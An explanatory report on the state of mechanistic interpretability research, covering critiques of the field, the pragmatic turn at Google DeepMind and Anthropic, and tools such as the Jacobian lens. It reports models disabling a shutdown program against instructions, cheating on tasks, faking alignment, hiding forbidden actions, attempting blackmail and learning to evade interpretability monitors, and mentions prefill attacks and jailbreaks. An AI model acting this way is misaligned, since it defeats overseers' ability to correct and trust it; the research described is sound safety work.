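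All three replied before Goodfire and the Anthropic fellow published their measurements, so "hunch" is now too harsh a word for the claim that single neurons are readable. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure is for the whole computation and Cammarata's is for its parts. Cammarata accepts some of the objection. He told MIT Technology Review that his findings are not a full solution and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

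Readable neurons would help with safety only if they let researchers predict what a model will do. testingthewaters argues that an explanation should predict behavior in new situations, where dangerous surprises are likely. One proposed test is to invent a random environment with hidden rules, show the model some observations from it, and ask the model what will happen next. The model could not have learned those rules in training, so a list of what its neurons usually do might not help much in predicting its answer.

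The first practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering a model with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models through further training.

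Researchers also used neurons to help show that most of the "unlearning" methods in the study, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who learned this might decide differently about releasing a model. This finding comes closer to what Amodei wanted than the detection results do, because a model with hidden dangerous knowledge can look safe in an ordinary test.

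### Models built to be readable

OpenAI has tried building language models that are easier to understand from the start. In November 2025 a team led by Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's research on sparse autoencoders, published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

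The researchers then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task. One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe completely. Two neurons in the first layer detect a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. Across similar simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

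The researchers estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. At that rate, a weight-sparse equivalent of a model that cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is very small by current standards.

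No company is likely to build its main product this way. The researchers have some early results from a cheaper use, training a sparse model to mirror the computation of an existing ordinary model so that people can study the readable copy. Like a sparse autoencoder, that copy would be a substitute that may differ from the original. If Cammarata is right about ordinary networks, researchers may not need a substitute.

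## The case that the money was misdirected

Critics of mechanistic interpretability often combine three different charges: that nobody will ever fully understand a large neural network, that doing so may be possible but will take too long to help, and that the field drew people and money away from better safety work. These charges have different consequences for funders. If the goal is impossible, more money can't help, but if progress is only slow, more money might be what the field needs. Interpretability could also have crowded out better work even while making steady progress.

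### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, made the best-known case that the goal is out of reach. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and the essay was partly a reply to the one Amodei had published a few weeks earlier. The argument has four steps:

1. A large neural network is a complex system. Huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections, and the whole has properties that none of the parts has.
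2. Scientists don't explain complex systems by starting with the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.
3. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and nobody is likely to reduce what they do to a paragraph. If someone could, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job.
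4. Shortening an explanation means leaving out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should put less money into mechanistic interpretability, and that anyone planning for AI safety should assume the field will not succeed.

Few interpretability researchers would dispute that neural networks are complex systems. But the claim about how scientists explain such systems is only partly right, because biologists study life at several levels, from genes to populations. Ecologists can predict the size of a deer population without knowing any genetics, but nobody could have discovered by counting patients that a change in a single gene causes sickle cell disease. Potts adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, since they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

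Biology also shows the limits of this reply. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) lists the objection that knowing the body's mechanisms does not let researchers reliably predict whether a new drug will work. AI researchers may likewise be able to trace particular faults in a model but not guarantee how the whole model will behave.

The demand for a short explanation is the weakest step. Engineers don't memorize a large computer program; they look up the part they need. A commenter on Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), another prominent critique, estimated that an explanation 1,000 times shorter than a trillion-parameter model would run to about 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. No one could read all of it, but people could search it to answer a particular question. Explanations can also be short because they use ideas the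 reader already has. For example, "The model works out which state Dallas is in" takes one line, though it could not replace the model.

The point about unusual cases is much stronger. Supporters accepted it in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wrote that a safety claim has to cover every input. It makes a complete safety guarantee look very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out useful explanations of particular behaviors. Researchers have already tested several such explanations experimentally.

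### A list of disappointments

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that companies and research institutes have spent millions of dollars over a decade and a half with "roughly nonexistent" returns. The table lists the methods they cite.

| Method | Early promise | What went wrong, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, from 2015 | Computer-generated images seemed to show what a neuron detects, such as whiskers | Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and typical images are too strange to interpret |
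| Saliency maps | They highlight the parts of a picture that seem to drive a decision | Some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers |
| Finding the sentences that most activate a neuron in the language model BERT | One neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern | The pattern vanished on a different set of texts |
| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in 2023 | Researchers found parts involved in one task | It took months, and the parts explained less when the task's format changed slightly |
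| Sparse autoencoders | They seemed to offer a readable dictionary of concepts | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

These disappointments are real, but the list makes the record look worse than it is. Saliency maps connect a model's inputs to its outputs without identifying internal mechanisms, so they are poor evidence about mechanistic interpretability. Much of the decade and a half came before the field took its present shape in 2020. Interpretability researchers found some of these faults themselves, including the poor results for sparse autoencoders, which suggests the field can correct its mistakes.

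The list also leaves out induction heads, the indirect-object circuit and modular addition, where the explanations have survived serious tests. "Roughly nonexistent" is therefore wrong as a description of scientific knowledge, though it is much closer to the truth for tools that beat a baseline.

Potts answers the charge of poor returns by listing models that interpretability helped improve. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of a picture a network relied on, and used it to build an image classifier that was among the best of its time. More recently, researchers improved image transformers after studying their internal behavior. But Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, including informal work by engineers trying to improve a product. Under such a broad definition the field could hardly fail, and its successes would be little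 evidence of whether the money spent on circuits and sparse autoencoders was worthwhile.

### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons, such as a pattern that separates honest answers from lies. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove knowledge that could be misused.

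Their main evidence for starting at this level is that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove whole layers, so single parts seem to matter less than how they are organized. That is a good reason to be careful with single parts, but circuit researchers can study this redundancy too, as Wang and colleagues did when they found backup heads.

The two approaches also share much of their research. Representation engineering reads and changes activations, and it relies on the idea that concepts correspond to directions, which *Zoom In* proposed in 2020. Its tools are closely related to linear probes and steering vectors. If representation engineering counts as interpretability, the successes that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe contradict their claim that the returns were close to nothing. Otherwise, those successes suggest that some of the money should have gone to simpler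 methods.

The critics' own objection about unusual cases can also be made against representation engineering. A single direction for honesty is a much shorter description than a circuit, so it probably leaves out more. Hendrycks has a stake in this method because he helped develop it, just as Amodei has a stake in the work of Anthropic's team.

### Would understanding make AI safer?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, asked how understanding a network would prevent harm. Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might help, and Segerie objected to nearly all of them. He argued more generally that for almost any safety goal, a method without interpretability would probably work better.

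Segerie spent the most time on detecting deception, which he considered the field's main purpose. Explaining an arbitrary circuit, such as the one that chooses between "Mary" and "John", does not help reveal a deceptive model. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. Hubinger had also pointed out that a model could be disposed to deceive without currently thinking about it, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, so a scan of the model's current thoughts would not find the deception.

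Segerie expected that developers would be more likely to discover deception through ordinary prompts, and that reading a model's written reasoning would be easier than reading its activations. But a model's account of its reasoning can be false, as Claude's was when it explained how it did addition.

Another proposal was to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. Segerie replied that features are not dangerous in themselves. A feature for guns might only mean that the model can recognize a gun. He argued that the properties that matter, such as the ability to hack, come from many features working together, so a model could be dangerous even if every feature looked harmless. Researchers had already automatically labeled the neurons of image classifiers, and he saw no sign that this had changed how anyone made those classifiers safer.

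He also asked what a fully reverse-engineered model would look like. If it were readable code that could do everything GPT-4 does, the code would be dangerous, because people could use it to build stronger systems. If it were a map of the model's abilities, developers could get much the same information by testing the model. Published diagrams were already hard to follow. He estimated that properly explaining the indirect-object circuit, which covers the choice of one word in a small model, would take a three-hour video.

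Segerie also did not expect interpretability to predict what future models would do. Researchers had measured performance and noticed sudden gains in ability during training, then looked for the mechanism.

Some supporters hoped to learn new facts about the world by studying a model's internals. Segerie objected that a study of the chess program AlphaZero had looked only for concepts that people already knew. Later in 2023, Schut and colleagues weakened this objection by extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to expert players. Segerie was impressed, though he expected future AI systems to teach people such things directly.

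His objections to other routes were shorter:

- Governments could use interpretability to regulate AI or to justify a slowdown. He thought behavioral tests and public demonstrations were more direct ways to do this.
- Developers could reward models in training for looking safe to an interpretability tool. The models might learn to hide from the tool instead, a danger Amodei later warned about too.
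- Developers could search for harmful behavior by altering a model's activations instead of its inputs, then train the behavior away. He found this promising, but saw no guarantee that it would catch deception.
- AI systems could interpret more powerful ones. He thought that systems able to do this would already be dangerous.

One commenter objected that nobody can foresee the uses of a basic discovery, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie answered that this argument would defend any research. Another commenter compared the problem to superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Scientists might learn how superconductors work and still fail to design one that factories can make cheaply, the commenter said, while engineers might make progress through trial and error. A Google DeepMind researcher defended the field more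 specifically, arguing that interpretability could strengthen other safety methods. For example, if two AI systems debated a question, each could challenge the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments.

Segerie later graded his own essay. He was surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, thought he had underrated methods for controlling models through their activations, and said he had probably been wrong that interpretability would do harm by speeding up AI progress. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more traditional methods at a practical task on a realistic model. His critique is stronger as a demand that researchers explain how a result would be used than as a forecast, because new methods changed several of his answers within about a year.

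### Tools that engineers don't use

Stephen Casper of MIT made a narrower criticism in a series of essays for engineers, which Segerie summarizes. He judges a tool by whether it helps the people who build and repair AI systems. By early 2023, no company was publicly known to have used an interpretability technique on a leading commercial model. Interpretability research had not given the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion a convenient way to filter unwanted pictures, so they compared a numerical summary of each picture with summaries of banned concepts and blocked close matches.

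Casper blamed the field's habits of picking examples that worked, studying toy problems, relying on slow human analysis and rarely combining methods. He also said researchers judged their results against other interpretability research, whereas an engineer would compare every available solution to the same problem. Segerie cited a 2023 attack that made leading chatbots answer harmful requests, which its inventors developed without having to interpret any model's internals. He suspected that interpretability researchers would have celebrated wildly if they had achieved the same thing with their own methods.

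Casper did list some work that impressed him. In one project, researchers tried to make a classifier that almost never missed a description of an injury. People searched for its mistakes using software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, and the researchers then trained the classifier on those mistakes. Its miss rate on ordinary examples fell from 2.5% to 0.003%. But a person using the software could still find a new mistake in 26 minutes, up from 13, so the classifier was only about twice as hard to fool on purpose. The interpretability part of the software was also very simple.

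Many researchers have accepted this criticism, which doesn't imply that the field's goals are impossible. Casper co-wrote the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, and Google DeepMind's team thanked him for making some of its arguments before it did. One part of the criticism is now out of date, because Anthropic used steering to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, two and a half years after Casper's essays. Steering was one of the simplest methods available.

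Potts, who defends the field, comes close to conceding that it is too slow to rely on for now. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he says, he would base his near-term judgments on a massive program of hostile behavioral testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such testing to start failing as models are used in riskier situations. This split is reasonable if there is enough time, but the long-term investment is worth less the sooner AI becomes dangerous.

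### Did it crowd out other work?

There is good evidence that interpretability attracted a large share of newcomers to AI safety. Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 at ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, were about interpretability. The research group Apart's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. A year later, mechanistic interpretability was still one of the three research directions that excited the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), along with black-box evaluations and governance.

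Popularity alone doesn't show that better work went undone. Without interpretability, some of these students might have joined another safety project, but others might never have entered the field. Segerie called interpretability very good at recruiting technical people, though he thought most of them should move on to something else. He was less sure that experienced researchers had overinvested in it. Even the commenter who compared it to Galileo's astronomy agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing it.

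The charge that beginners' time was misdirected in 2023 is therefore fairly convincing. It is harder to apply to the money, because AI companies and startup investors supplied most of it and might not have spent it on other safety research.

### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

When Google DeepMind's team announced in 2025 that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for saying so openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He blamed a culture of "genius worship", particularly of Olah, for keeping the approach dominant for years. He also said his doubts had led him to leave interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research problems he published with three colleagues in 2021.

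His explanation at the time was milder. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, he said the list focused on specific problems, such as making models honest and detecting unexpected abilities, that were more tractable and more neglected than "interpretability" in general. This supports his claim that he doubted the field's prospects. But a field can also be less neglected because many people are already working on it, which is no reason to expect it to fail.

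The clearest early warning is the 2022 essay by Woodside and Hendrycks, which gave transparency, their broader term for this research, the highest rating for importance and the lowest for tractability. They said the field had never found a solid approach and had missed its own goals. They also collected other people's criticisms, without endorsing all of them. The table compares some of the essay's points with what happened later.

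| Point in the 2022 essay | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Researchers had failed to find functions that someone else had hidden in a model | Overtaken by 2025, when more than one team found a flaw that Anthropic had planted |
| The field had no metrics, which usually drive progress in machine learning | Largely right. Google DeepMind's team later said that measurable tasks would have sped up its work on sparse autoencoders |
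| The field's findings had not helped anyone improve models | Overtaken. Potts credits induction heads with leading to better state space models |
| Networks were becoming harder to understand, and researchers were unlikely to reverse this | Doubtful. Cammarata found that improved designs made an image classifier's neurons much easier to interpret |
| Even labels for every neuron might not make a model understandable, and the labels could be very messy | Half right. Most neurons tested in 2026 had one main function, but nobody can yet combine the labels to predict a large model's behavior |

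Woodside and Hendrycks were right that progress would be hard and that the lack of metrics was a serious problem. They did not predict that sparse autoencoders would disappoint, and could hardly have, because the method only became popular in late 2023. It is therefore too strong to call the events that led Google DeepMind's team to change course "entirely foreseeable".

The charge of hero worship is harder to test. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an outsider who had heard about bad results for sparse autoencoders doubted that "so many talented people went astray". Hendrycks had this kind of deference in mind, but one forum post is only an anecdote. Deference also can't explain how the field began. Amodei recalls that for decades most people thought neural networks were impossible to understand, so Olah started out arguing against the accepted view.

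Supporters also knew about the risk, and funding research that is unlikely to succeed can be sensible even if it fails. To show that this investment was a mistake from the start, critics would need to show that its chance of success was too low to justify choosing it over other uses of the same people and money, given the potential benefit. The 2022 essay used ratings of one to three dots and gave no probability of success or deadline for results.

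## The case for using the skills on practical safety problems

Some researchers accept much of this criticism but think the field's people and tools are still valuable. They favor pragmatic interpretability, which Google DeepMind's team adopted in December 2025. Anthropic's team moved much closer to it a year later.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

Nanda had already lost confidence in the original goal. Wiblin introduced their July 2025 interview by reporting that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". On December 1, Nanda and seven colleagues published their team's new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

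They gave two main reasons for the change. One was that models had become more interesting to study. Some now recognized tests, cheated on tasks to earn rewards, or pretended to share their developers' aims, which earlier models had rarely or never done. Researchers had also learned to create "model organisms", models they deliberately train to misbehave in a known way so they can check whether a method finds the right answer.

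The other reason was disappointment with the progress towards full understanding, including the team's own. Several obstacles remained:

- Sparse autoencoders still made large errors, which showed no sign of going away.
- Backup parts, like those in the indirect-object circuit, made it hard to interpret experiments that disable part of a model.
- Modern models choose words partly at random, reason at length and use software tools over many steps. An explanation of how a model picks one word covers little of this.
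- Models built to be readable were still far too expensive to compete with ordinary ones.

The team now thinks a network has some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Nearly all the field's successes came from the clear structure. The team is willing to use methods that ignore the rules of thumb or only limit the harm they can do. That is a large concession, because a rare and dangerous behavior could depend on one of those rules. It also gives up the kind of guarantee that Elhage and colleagues hoped for in 2022.

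The researchers acknowledged that "in a strictly technical sense" they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering. They still wanted some people to attempt it, as one bet among several, but they thought a typical interpretability researcher would do more good on practical problems.

This advice depends partly on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will arrive. The team takes seriously the possibility that it will arrive in two to five years, and wants its work to be useful within about ten. Someone who is confident that AGI is decades away has less reason to hurry, although the team argues that frequent checks against reality would speed up longer-term research too.

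### What the team learned from 2024

The researchers spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now say they made significant tactical errors. They judged each new design by how accurately it reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. A perfect score would have been very informative, but nobody expected one, and it was unclear what a better but imperfect score meant. For example, if a new design cut the error from 20% to 15%, researchers still wouldn't know what they could do with it that they couldn't do with earlier SAEs.

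The team had hoped that SAEs would provide a readable description of any activation. It says that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues popularized the method, it learned little about whether SAEs could do this.

Practical tests were much more informative. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable latents would handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. They were better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as latents that indicate whether a model has learned any facts about a person or place in its input.

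The team had cut back its SAE research earlier in 2025. It saw some use in the method but said it "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment", an unusually direct judgment of the returns from people who did the research.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team's new procedure is meant to stop researchers from fooling themselves. Researchers first choose a *North Star*, a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Since they can't study future models yet, they then choose a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

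Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly designed test and miss every carefully planned deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal, and to change the task when that happens.

When a project starts from curiosity instead, the team recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the discovery. A correct prediction about the model's behavior is enough, as long as it makes sense without interpretability jargon. Finding a latent that seems to represent "being tested" is weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector made from prompts about tests changes how often the model attempts blackmail.

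The last part of the procedure is *method minimalism*, which means trying the simplest methods first. Researchers start by changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, and using probes or steering vectors. They might also try a prefill attack, in which they write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. They develop more complicated methods only if these fail.

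### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

The team used this procedure to investigate an alarming result from an experiment in which a model solves a series of math problems on a computer. The model is told that the computer will shut it down before it can finish. Some models disabled the shutdown program to prevent this, even after reading the instruction "please let us shut you down".

The goal was to tell whether behavior that looks misaligned really is, or has a harmless explanation. White-box methods would have taken a lot of resources to use on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. To test this explanation, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini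 then complied every time, and they ended their investigation.

The explanation may not hold for other models. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified prompt. The Google DeepMind team couldn't examine those models.

This finding was useful, but the researchers never looked inside the model. If their years of interpretability work helped, it was by giving them experience in forming and testing explanations, which they admit other scientists also have.

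Another project did need access to the internals. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised in a mentoring program, wanted to control what a model learns when every training example contains the same misleading cue and nobody can change the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The method can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in many other ways.

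### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in priorities on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

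Lindsey describes three lines of research:

1. **Monitoring unspoken misalignment.** Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so the team wants to detect bad intentions directly from activations.
2. **Finding the causes of unwanted behavior.** Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation influenced it.
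3. **Basic science of model cognition and generalization.** The team still studies how models think, and how training in one setting affects their behavior in others.

According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the announcement, researchers in these investigations change the context, generate the model's response repeatedly, examine its activations and look for the components responsible. AI agents have made some early progress in finding those components.

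According to the same commentary, Anthropic doesn't yet consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be a main line of defense, but it can already catch some problems that black-box monitoring misses. It is therefore worth running as an extra check, though developers can't treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a model is safe. White-box monitoring also falls far short of Anthropic's goal for 2027.

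### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* illustrates it with the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer "eight", and the lens can reveal the word "spider" even if the model never writes it.

Gurnee and colleagues described the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers, **h**. After the last layer, the model multiplies **h** by a fixed matrix, *W*, to score every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* to **h** in earlier layers too. This often produces nonsense, because those layers store information in a different format.

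The Jacobian lens converts the format first. Researchers calculate how a tiny change to **h** at layer *ℓ* and position *t* would affect the last layer's numbers at that position and every later one, *t′*. These sensitivities form a matrix called a Jacobian. They average it over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂**h**(last layer, *t′*) / ∂**h**(*ℓ*, *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*

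To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J*, rescale the result, and multiply by *W*. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

Suppose **h** is (2, 1), and in the last layer the first number is the score for "eight" and the second is the score for "spider". The logit lens would rank "eight" first, by 2 to 1. If the rows of *J* are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the Jacobian lens converts **h** to (2, 3), so "spider" comes first. (This leaves out the rescaling.)

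Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. If a change raises the score for "spider" by 0.6 in each of ten contexts, its average effect is 0.6. If it raises the score by 0.9 in one context and not at all in the other nine, the average is 0.09.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. It also showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the model's answer didn't mention them. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

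The model also seems to use these representations. When the researchers suppressed them, it could still write fluently but struggled with more complex unspoken reasoning. The researchers compare the representations to a "global workspace", a proposed system in the human brain that makes a small selection of information available to many mental processes. Anthropic published outside commentaries on the work, including one by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues and one by Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

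The lens can mislead in several ways:

- It only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express.
- Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model, and most of the model's features lie outside the part it can read.
- A single word can be ambiguous. "Fake" might mean that the model thinks it is being tested, or only that it is reading fiction.
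- It identifies a concept but not the computation that produced it. *a review of anthropic's global workspace paper* calls it a cheap improvement on the logit lens that finds a model's variables, not its algorithms.

Experiments that remove a concept also need care. Removing the words linked to testing sometimes made the model behave maliciously, which suggests that it had been behaving well because it knew it was in a test. But the Google DeepMind team points out that the direction researchers remove in such experiments might also contain something related to misbehavior, in which case removing it could itself cause the bad behavior.

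Some of the lens's errors come from the averaging, because a few text positions produce very noisy sensitivities. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reduced this problem by sorting activations into clusters and calculating a separate Jacobian for each. They then combined the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

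The original study also led to a new training method. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so they were affecting behavior. But training could also make reassuring words appear in the lens without making the model safer, the kind of problem Amodei warned about.

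### Natural language autoencoders

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but its compressed version is a description in ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. One language model, the activation verbalizer, writes the description, and another model tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

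A description could reveal things that a list of single words would miss, for example that the model suspects it is being tested and is considering how to respond. As with an SAE, researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance.

The verbalizer can make things up. Suppose researchers give it an activation from a model processing text about Dallas. Its explanation might mention Texas because the activation contains that information, or because the verbalizer learned in training that Dallas is in Texas. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh quotes the method's developers, who warn that the verbalizer could "describe structure that is not actually present" and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular explanation.

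Accurate reconstruction doesn't fully solve this problem, because the second model could rebuild the activation from the true parts of a description and ignore an invented sentence. Investigators therefore need to confirm important claims another way, such as by changing the activation and checking whether the model's behavior changes as the description implies.

### Does discovery need a plan?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the Google DeepMind team's approach in the comments on its statement. He argued, like the commenter who cited Galileo, that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody can predict the benefits of the biggest ones. He added that Newton and Darwin might never have developed their theories if they had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years.

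Ngo also worried that practical research might end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. A method that stops models from behaving differently in tests, for example, might be used mainly for this rather than to help engineers fix the models. He wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a solution works.

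Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. He thought monitoring models' written reasoning and improving human oversight could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, even if nobody could be certain beforehand that they would work. Ngo didn't deny that such work might reduce risk, but thought its success would depend too much on luck.

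The Google DeepMind team partly agrees with Ngo. It says undirected research might well produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team thinks curiosity-driven research is already too common because researchers enjoy it.

Some of the best evidence for Ngo's view comes from Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Its much-praised work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with the question of what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction that represents it. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful during the research. His group also studies new models before almost anyone else, so it is more likely than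 most to find something interesting by exploring.

Even so, Ngo's argument has the same problem as Amodei's case for patience, because a discovery that takes decades may come too late to help.

### The "pragmatic interpretability trap"

yogesh makes almost the opposite criticism, that practical interpretability may fail to be practical. Research can aim to understand a model or to improve a measurable result, and these aims often conflict. A researcher who studies internals has to do extra work, then compete against simpler methods that don't need it. If funders and colleagues count only the measurable result, they will drop research that taught them something but didn't beat the simpler method. Eventually nobody will ask whether they understand the model any better.

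In yogesh's view, natural language autoencoders don't explain how a model works, and they might not make anyone safer as monitors if they describe thoughts the model never had. He would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding how models work or to improving the metric.

The Google DeepMind team had already answered part of this objection, because its proxy tasks can test understanding. In one example, teams looked for a flaw that Anthropic had planted in a model. The DeepMind team also doesn't require every project to beat a simpler method. A correct and surprising prediction is enough if the aim is to understand some behavior that matters for safety.

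But people can pass even a test of understanding by other means. The flaw in that exercise was a hidden goal, and the people looking for it had a dataset that included the suspicious documents used to train the model, so some of them could succeed with what amounted to a sophisticated text search. The trap is a real risk, though researchers can avoid it with better tests. The Jacobian lens is some evidence that the two aims can coexist, since researchers learned about the structure of a model's reasoning and safety auditors got a new tool from the same study.

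Another commenter on the team's statement worried that simple methods work only because current models are easy to fool. A smarter model might recognize a prefill attack and refuse to reveal anything. The commenter suggested training model organisms to expect such attacks and testing the methods on those. Someone who replied supported building models to test one specific prediction like this, but doubted that open-ended exploration of artificial models would reveal much about real ones. That seems a reasonable compromise, because developers will most need methods that still work on models that expect the attacks.

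### Failure or a response to new models?

Google DeepMind changed direction mostly because its original plan had not worked. More capable models make full understanding more valuable, so their arrival would have been a reason to continue if the team had been close to that goal. Months before announcing the change, the team had already cut back its SAE research, and Nanda had publicly given up on the most ambitious version of the goal. The new models had more influence on what the researchers chose to do next than on their decision to change direction.

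Changes in the models explain more of Anthropic's decision. Lindsey is mainly concerned that developers are losing the ability to monitor models by reading what they write, and outside evidence supports him. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

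This also makes some of Google DeepMind's 2025 advice look less secure. The team recommended reading a model's written reasoning before trying anything more complicated, because doing so worked surprisingly well. If that reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will need white-box methods more often, which will strengthen the case for investing in them.

Still, Anthropic could have added safety work to its existing program. Instead, it moved the team's main effort away from full decomposition, which suggests that its leaders no longer expected that program to produce what they needed in time. Sina says Anthropic's researchers had gradually realized that complete reverse-engineering might be impossible in the short term, though this may be the commentator's interpretation. Neither team has shown that the goal is impossible in the long run, and Goodfire's researchers are still pursuing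 it.

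## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to find or change. In 2024 and 2025, several teams tested SAEs on detecting a chosen concept, steering a model towards it and removing a model's knowledge of it. The simpler methods mostly did better, though other researchers have since improved some of the SAE results a lot. SAEs have a better record at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

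### Detecting harmful requests

The best-known test came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025. Smith and colleagues wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting prompts that ask for something harmful. Some of these prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and they still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked.

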